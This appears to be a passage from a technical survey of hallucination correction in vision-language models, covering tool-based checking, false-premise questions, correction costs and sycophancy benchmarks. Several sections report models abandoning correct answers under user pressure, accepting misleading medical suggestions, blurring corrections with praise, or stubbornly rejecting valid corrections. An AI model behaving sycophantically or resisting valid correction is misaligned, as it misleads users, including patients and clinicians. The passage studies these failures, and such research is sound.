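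One of RelCheck's safeguards would block some useful corrections of false premises. The program rejects any rewrite that changes fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters, to prevent wholesale changes that might introduce new errors. Changing "It looks like a Burmese." to "There is no cat." would pass. But the more helpful "There is no cat in this photo. The animal on the sofa is a dog, probably a chocolate Labrador" is about 70 characters longer than the original, so the program would reject it and return the original, wrong answer. A limit that suits small repairs to a description should not apply when the whole answer rests on a false premise.

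### Newer models and newer tools

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Kestrel*, compared several methods on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, two small open models from 2025. Their own system, Kestrel, uses SAM3, which outlines every instance of a named thing in an image. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question. It then turns the question into claims to check and names the objects involved.
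2. SAM3 looks for the objects. The program collects outlines, boxes and enlarged views, and the model converts them into short statements about existence, number, colour or position.
3. The model judges each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, using only this evidence and citing it.
4. The model may change its answer only if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise it keeps the answer and gathers more, for up to three rounds.

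The comparison also includes Woodpecker, with Qwen3-VL replacing every component except the visual checks, and a version of Qwen3-VL that can call a tool to zoom in on part of the image. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL. The last column shows the MME total, out of 800, and the others show accuracy on POPE questions, with images from three collections.

| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | A-OKVQA, adversarial | GQA, adversarial | MME total |
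|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.00% | 86.20% | 81.87% | 81.50% | 731.66 |
| Woodpecker | 89.97% | 87.10% | 83.33% | 82.77% | 731.66 |
| Zoom tool | 91.03% | 86.13% | 78.03% | 78.30% | 743.33 |
| Kestrel | 91.53% | 87.53% | 86.76% | 86.27% | 760.00 |

Woodpecker added only 0.4 to 2.6 points across all the POPE settings and both models, compared with 24 points for mPLUG-Owl in 2023. On MME, it left Qwen3-VL's total unchanged, although the paper lists a 10-point gain beside that result. It lowered InternVL3.5's total from 743.33 to 715.01, with losses in counting, position and colour. The formula above predicts this pattern, because a better model gives Woodpecker fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

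The zoom tool helped with randomly chosen absent objects but lowered accuracy by more than three points in two of the adversarial settings. An enlarged view contains more detail, but the same model still has to interpret it. A model biased toward reporting an object may be more likely to mistake a vague shape for that object when the shape fills the view. Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that access to a tool does not guarantee better checking.

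Experiments with parts of Kestrel support the same conclusion. On 9,000 POPE questions with COCO images, Qwen3-VL was right 87.37% of the time. Simple self-correction raised that to 87.44%, and SAM3 without the later steps raised it to 87.50%. The complete system reached 89.45%. When the model had to judge the outlines and boxes without the written statements, accuracy was 88.61%, so converting the tool's output into text accounted for 0.84 points of the 2.08-point gain.

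Mao and colleagues report accuracy but not how often each method denied that an object was present when it was. They say Kestrel kept most of the initially correct answers. Since POPE is balanced, even a real gain in accuracy could come with more false alarms, as it did in 2023.

Correction also takes time. Kestrel needed 18.75 seconds per question on average, against 0.78 for Qwen3-VL alone. Most of the benefit came from the first round, which took 12 seconds and brought accuracy to 89.28%. Other methods that detect and then correct errors require three to five model calls in sequence, or external vision models, for every answer, according to *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026).

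Another option is to check the reasoning as well as the reply. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a system that checks whether each object named in a reasoning step is likely to be present, then uses Grounding DINO to look for it. This could help when replies are short. In the newspaper case, the reply needed only to give a position, but the reasoning named the magazine, which a detector could have looked for. The developer needs access to the reasoning, which not every commercial model provides.

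### What the tests say about false premises

The papers on Woodpecker, RelCheck, Kestrel and SSAV report tests on POPE, MME or image descriptions, but none on false claims embedded in a question. Kestrel and SSAV seem better suited to such claims than Woodpecker because both take what they check from the question. A developer could test this on the false-premise questions in *HaloQuest*, with matched true-premise questions added.

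The closest results come from systems that correct answers without outside tools. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1.3 million examples to mark phrases that the image does not support. When their system, REVERSE, detects such a phrase while writing, it goes back and tries again. They report improvements of up to 34% over earlier methods on HaloQuest, especially on questions with false premises or too little context.

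The same paper independently tests Woodpecker on descriptions. Woodpecker reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 50.0% to 45.8% with LLaVA-1.5, but only from 52.0% to 51.0% with the newer LLaVA-MORE. REVERSE reduced the share for LLaVA-1.5 to 37.0%, or to 13.6% with a stricter threshold. In a second test of descriptions, however, the stricter threshold cut the share of real objects that the model mentioned from 52.2% to 26.9%.

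*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* tested claims embedded in questions, and also included questions with no false claim. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the router's choices whether the object in the question was absent from the image. If it predicted absence, the program prompted the model with the question again, adding an instruction to check for that object and say if it was missing.

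The test used pairs of photos, one with the object and one from which an editing program had removed it. People checked the answers. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy over both kinds of photo rose from 66.75% to 89.00% on 120 pairs from the GQA collection, and from 83.39% to 95.57% on 115 pairs from the OBER collection. A general instruction to look carefully helped less than one that named the object. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the classifier's threshold worked less well on OBER than on the GQA images used to set it.

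A developer without that access could try a detector in place of the classifier. The detector would search for each object named in the question. If it did not find one, the program would leave the answer unchanged and ask the model directly whether that object was there. It would dispute the object's presence only if the model also said no.

Having the model check each objection the tools raise is untested, but like a second check of each premise, it should remove far more false alarms than catches. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions mention an absent object and that the tools perform as RelCheck's rebuilt version of Woodpecker did in the adversarial test. Following the tools alone would catch about 41 of the 50 false premises and raise about 198 false alarms. If the model then checked each objection with the average accuracy on PVFH-Bench's direct questions, and its errors were independent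 of the detector's, about 32 catches and 5 false alarms would remain. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because a small or half-hidden object could mislead both systems.

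## Using the checks in a conversation

A developer can run a check that takes little compute on every question, then run one that takes more where it seems necessary. The developer also has to decide how a reply should word a correction and what the model should do when the user disputes its answer.

### What each check costs

A simple unit of cost is the model call, meaning one request to a model. The counts below assume a question with four premises.

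| Procedure | Model calls per question | Model calls per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | 1 | 1,000 |
| Separate description | 2 | 2,000 |
| Premise checking | 6 | 6,000 |
| Tool-based correction | At least 5, plus detector runs | At least 5,000, plus detector runs |

Premise checking takes six calls if one text-only request extracts the premises and writes the neutral questions, four requests check the premises, and a final request compares the findings with the claims and answers the user. It would take eight calls if each step had its own request. The count for tools is based on Woodpecker, which uses one call for the original answer, three for language steps and at least one for a question about an attribute.

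Price and waiting time depend on more than the number of calls. The four premise checks can run at the same time, so the user waits for three rounds rather than six. With one reusable description, five questions about the same photo take six calls instead of ten. Output length also matters. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) timed 1,200 items on one graphics processor. Direct answers took 2 minutes 9 seconds, and answers with written reasoning took 7 minutes 39 seconds, about 3.6 times as long.

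### Checking only the flagged questions

The model can first answer every question under a warning prompt, and the program can run the full premise check only when that answer contains an objection. A question then takes one call if the first answer contains no objection and seven if it does.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a false premise. The first pass uses the threshold model from the discussion of warnings, with the same quality of evidence (d′ = 2) throughout. The second uses the PVFH-Bench averages, which give a catch rate of 77.8% and, with four true premises, a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. The calculation assumes that the errors of the two passes are independent.

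| First pass flags | First-pass catch rate | First-pass false-alarm rate | Questions flagged | Model calls | Final catches, of 50 | Final false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no first pass) | – | – | 1,000 | 6,000 | 39 | 96 |
| Anything doubtful | 93% | 31% | 340 | 3,040 | 36 | 30 |
| Probable conflicts | 69% | 6.7% | 98 | 1,590 | 27 | 6 |
| Only clear conflicts | 31% | 0.6% | 21 | 1,130 | 12 | 1 |

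Checking everything catches the most, but produces more than twice as many false alarms as catches. Flagging anything doubtful halves the calls and removes two thirds of the false alarms, but loses three catches. The second pass is also worth having. With the first pass set to flag probable conflicts, its warning alone would give 35 catches and 63 false alarms. Adding the second pass would take about 590 more calls and remove 57 of those false alarms, but lose 8 catches.

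The first pass can use a low threshold for flagging mismatches, since the second pass filters its objections. A developer can't set this threshold directly, but can ask the model to flag any claim that might not match the image, and then measure how often it does so.

If the first pass misses a false premise, no later check can catch it. A first pass that flags probable conflicts misses 15 of the 50 false premises, so even a perfect second pass would catch only 35. Most of the misses may also involve one kind of claim. Without a warning, the models in FPCO-Dialog corrected only about 15% of false locations. A first pass with the same weakness would miss most of these, even if the second pass could have caught them. The program could send every question that mentions a position straight to the full check. If one question in ten mentions a position, this adds at most 600 calls.

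The weakest assumption here is that the two passes make errors independently. A dark photo may cause the same false alarm in both passes, which would leave more false alarms than the table shows. But the false premises that the first pass flags are probably the easier ones to detect, so the second pass may confirm more than 78% of them.

A developer can run the full check on a random sample of unflagged questions to find out what the first pass misses. The sample has to build up over time because, with 15 misses among 902 unflagged questions, a 2% sample has only about a one in four chance of including any of them.

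### Wording the correction

A model can object to a false claim without the user noticing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with text alone, giving seven models false statements based on exam questions in five languages. In some prompts, a student or professor assumed the statement was true and asked for search terms or academic papers on it, much as a user who asks about a cat's breed assumes the image shows a cat.

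The models pushed back in 65.3% of these replies, but typically fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used softer phrases, such as calling it "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all the replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies. In a study with 300 people, the researchers found that some replies that pushed back still came across as neutral or affirming, and that this ambiguity may leave a misconception in place.

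Those statements were academic facts, and a user who can see the photo may need less help to understand a correction. Still, a judge model might count "What a charming cat, though it could also be seen as a dog" as catching the user's mistake, while a blind user might remember a cat. The correction should come first, in a plain sentence that names the wrong detail and the right one. The rest of the reply depends on how the mistake affects the answer.

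| Situation | What the reply should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake affects the answer, and one real thing fits the description | Correct it, then answer about the real thing | "There is no cat in this photo. The dog on the sofa is probably a chocolate Labrador." |
| The mistake affects the answer, and several real things fit | Correct it, then ask which one the user means | "There is no cat, but there are three dogs. Which one do you mean?" |
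| The mistake only helps to locate something, and the answer is the same without it | Answer, using the right name in passing | "The cushion beside the dog is red." |

A clarifying question makes the user write another message, so it is worth asking only when the possible answers differ and are too many to list. In the licence-plate case from PVFH-Bench, the user might have meant either of two signs. The model could have replied that there is no plate, but that the "For Rent" sign is on the right and the "Chapman Court" sign is on the left. That would have been quicker than a question and more honest than the model's answer.

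In the last row, the reply lets the slip pass without repeating it. Saying "the cushion beside the cat" would be worse, because it would confirm the mistake. The model should correct even a harmless slip openly if the user can't see the photo, or if the reply will go into a record such as an insurance claim. Some slips need no repair, such as calling a settee a sofa. Correcting that would be pedantic and arguably a false alarm. If a user repeats a false description after an explicit correction, as in the later turns of FPCO-Dialog, the model can usually just use the right name.

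This rule is based on a judgement about what serves the user, not on a test result. Ma and colleagues recorded whether models corrected or cooperated, but did not ask users which they preferred.

### When text argues against the image

A user who reads "There is no cat" may insist that there is one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested whether models keep a right answer under this kind of pressure. Their dataset, ConText-VQA, consists of 920 multiple-choice questions about photos that all eleven models had answered correctly. For each question, the researchers picked a plausible wrong option and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it in four styles:

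- Repetition insists on the wrong answer.
- A logical message misreads visual details to support it, for instance by saying that a flying bird has folded wings.
- A credibility message claims expertise.
- An emotional message uses evocative language.

The researchers then reran the four commercial models with a reminder in the system prompt to examine the image carefully and answer according to what it shows. The table shows accuracy, which started at 100%, after one message. The last two columns are averages of the published scores.

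| Style | All 11 models | Four commercial models | The same four, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50.9% | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Logical | 43.5% | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Credibility | 51.3% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| Emotional | 61.5% | 55.0% | 60.4% |

One message cut average accuracy by about 48 points, and logical messages had the largest effect. The effect varied widely between models. After a logical message, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 90.7% of its right answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 10.5%. GPT-4o resisted most arguments but kept only 26.4% of its answers when the message simply repeated the wrong answer. Later messages had less effect than the first, though GPT-4o-mini was down to 12.0% after four rounds.

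The reminder raised each commercial model's average by 4.4 to 8.6 points, which is small compared with the losses. Zhang and colleagues tested it only against the first message. They also switched off reasoning, and the models are no longer current, so newer ones may resist better. The reminder includes an instruction to look at the image, but no warning that the user may be wrong and no guidance on handling a disagreement.

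### Misleading text beside medical images

More explicit instructions have done better in tests on medical images. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 multiple-choice questions about medical images, each with a wrong suggestion added in the voice of a patient, a medical student or a physician. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the wrong suggestion.

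They then tried three changes to the prompt. The first was an instruction to rely on the image and on medical knowledge, and never to accept a user's claim without verifying it. The second showed the model one example of blind agreement to avoid. The third added an example of independent reasoning.

| Model | No change | Instruction | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.98% | 32.15% | 29.87% | 28.49% |
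| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.42% | 39.89% | 38.40% | 36.55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.15% | 35.42% | 36.01% | 33.72% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 81.72% | 67.64% | 64.31% | 62.55% |
| Grok-2-Vision | 89.95% | 61.89% | 60.11% | 58.93% |
| LLaVA-Med V1.5 | 98.75% | 97.79% | 96.54% | 96.13% |

Most of the improvement for the commercial models in the table came with the plain instruction. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that often failed to follow instructions, hardly changed.

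The rates overstate how much the suggestions swayed the models. GPT-4.1 got about a third of the questions wrong without a suggestion. If those errors had fallen evenly on three wrong options, about 11% of its answers would have matched the suggestion anyway. Yuan and colleagues also kept only the prompts that had swayed models in preliminary trials, so ordinary users would probably sway them less often. GPT-4.1 went along with 67% of the suggestions that a student attributed to an authority, but 49% of those that a patient attributed to family or friends.

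In clinical use, the misleading text may come from a file rather than the user. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests ten models on 240 chest X-rays. Each model chose one of 12 findings for each X-ray, first from the image alone and then with one extra piece of context. A radiologist prepared a reliable version of each kind of context and a misleading version that pointed to a specific wrong finding. The table covers only cases that a model got right from the image alone, and averages the results over the models.

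| Context | Answers that became wrong, misleading version | Of those, share matching the false finding | Answers that became wrong, reliable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% | 28.1% |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% | 31.3% |
| Arrow drawn on the X-ray | 61.7% | 16.5% | 42.4% |
| Earlier X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% | 29.2% |

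Readers need the last column to interpret the first. A misleading earlier X-ray, taken from another patient, changed only 6.5 percentage points more answers than a genuine one from the same patient, so most of those changes look like instability. Accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing would give about 8%, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky. Misleading text, by contrast, changed many more answers than reliable text did, and most of the new answers named the false finding.

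Lee and colleagues also compared three system prompts on the 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly from the image alone. With the ordinary prompt, a misleading earlier report led to a wrong answer in 54.8% of cases and a misleading note in 76.7%. Naming the current image as the primary evidence in the prompt made no clear difference (57.5% and 75.3%). Telling the model to prefer the image when the context conflicted with it lowered the rates to 37.0% and 41.1%.

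The last two prompts suggest including a rule for conflicts in a warning, since calling the image important did not settle what GPT-5.5 should do about them. But this was a small pilot on one model, and the researchers did not rerun the test with the reliable context. The same rule might lead a model to dismiss an accurate report because it has misread the X-ray, which is a serious risk for models that read X-rays this badly.

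### When the user is right

Users also correct models that are wrong, and a model that has learned to resist false claims may reject true ones too. Pi and colleagues measured how models respond to both kinds of claim, using yes-or-no questions from MME. The correction rate is the share of its wrong answers that a model fixes when the user offers a correct opinion. The sycophancy rate is the share of its right answers that it changes to wrong ones when the user offers an incorrect opinion. The user's tone was mild, as in "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure."

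| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Correction rate | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.39% | 13.00% |
| Trained on examples of resisting misleading users | 6.18% | 0.55% |
| Prompted to describe the image and reflect on the user's opinion | 60.04% | 35.10% |

The training nearly eliminated sycophancy, but largely by making the model stick to its first answer. A more elaborate form of training, in which the model learned to describe and reflect, kept the correction rate at 28.86% with a sycophancy rate of 3.47%. Prompting instead made the model give way more often, whether the user was right or wrong. Its ability to tell valid corrections from false ones, measured by d′ with accepted valid corrections as catches and accepted false ones as false alarms, was about 0.7 before prompting and 0.6 after. These figures are approximate because the two rates come from different questions, but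 they give no sign that the prompt improved the model's judgement.

The stubbornness in this experiment therefore came from training, and is not evidence that a warning prompt would make a model stubborn. The prompts in EchoBench and MC-CXR might, since both tell the model to favour its own reading of the image. Yuan and colleagues say that their prompts did not reduce accuracy on neutral questions, but those questions contain no correct suggestion for the model to wrongly reject.

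Some models resisted correction even without such a prompt. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its answer was wrong and gave it the right one, it accepted the correction in only 17.42% of cases, compared with 91.19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet GPT-4.1 had accepted 59% of the wrong suggestions included with the question. One plausible reason is that the correction came after it had already answered. *Flattery in Motion* (2025), a study of models that take video as input, also found that models were most resistant to correction after explicitly endorsing a user's false statement. This is another reason for a reply not to repeat a false description, even when the user's mistake is harmless.

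*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) reports a related trade-off for moral judgements about images. Among 13 models, those that more often corrected themselves when a user disagreed also introduced more errors.

How much harm a model does by resisting objections depends on how often those objections are right. If a model gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong, and users dispute 60% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, they would raise 90 valid objections and 17 mistaken ones. At the rates in the table, the original Qwen model would fix 31 wrong answers and spoil 2 right ones, while the version trained to resist would fix 6 and spoil none. ConText-VQA contains only false objections, so the version trained to resist would score better on it.

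A program can avoid a fixed policy of yielding or resisting by checking the disputed fact again:

1. Turn the dispute into a neutral question, such as "What animal is on the sofa?", and ask it in a new request with the image but without the user's claim or the earlier answer.
2. If the result supports the user, accept the correction plainly and answer the original question again.
3. If the result clearly supports the earlier answer, keep it and name the visible detail that supports it.
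4. If the image can't settle the matter, say so, and continue on the user's word if nothing important depends on it.

This procedure is untested. It takes about three calls, but only when a user objects. Repeating a claim more forcefully would not change the result, because the new request leaves the claim out. The last step is for users who know something the photo doesn't show. If the animal is curled up with its face hidden and the user says it is their cat, the user is probably a better authority than the model.
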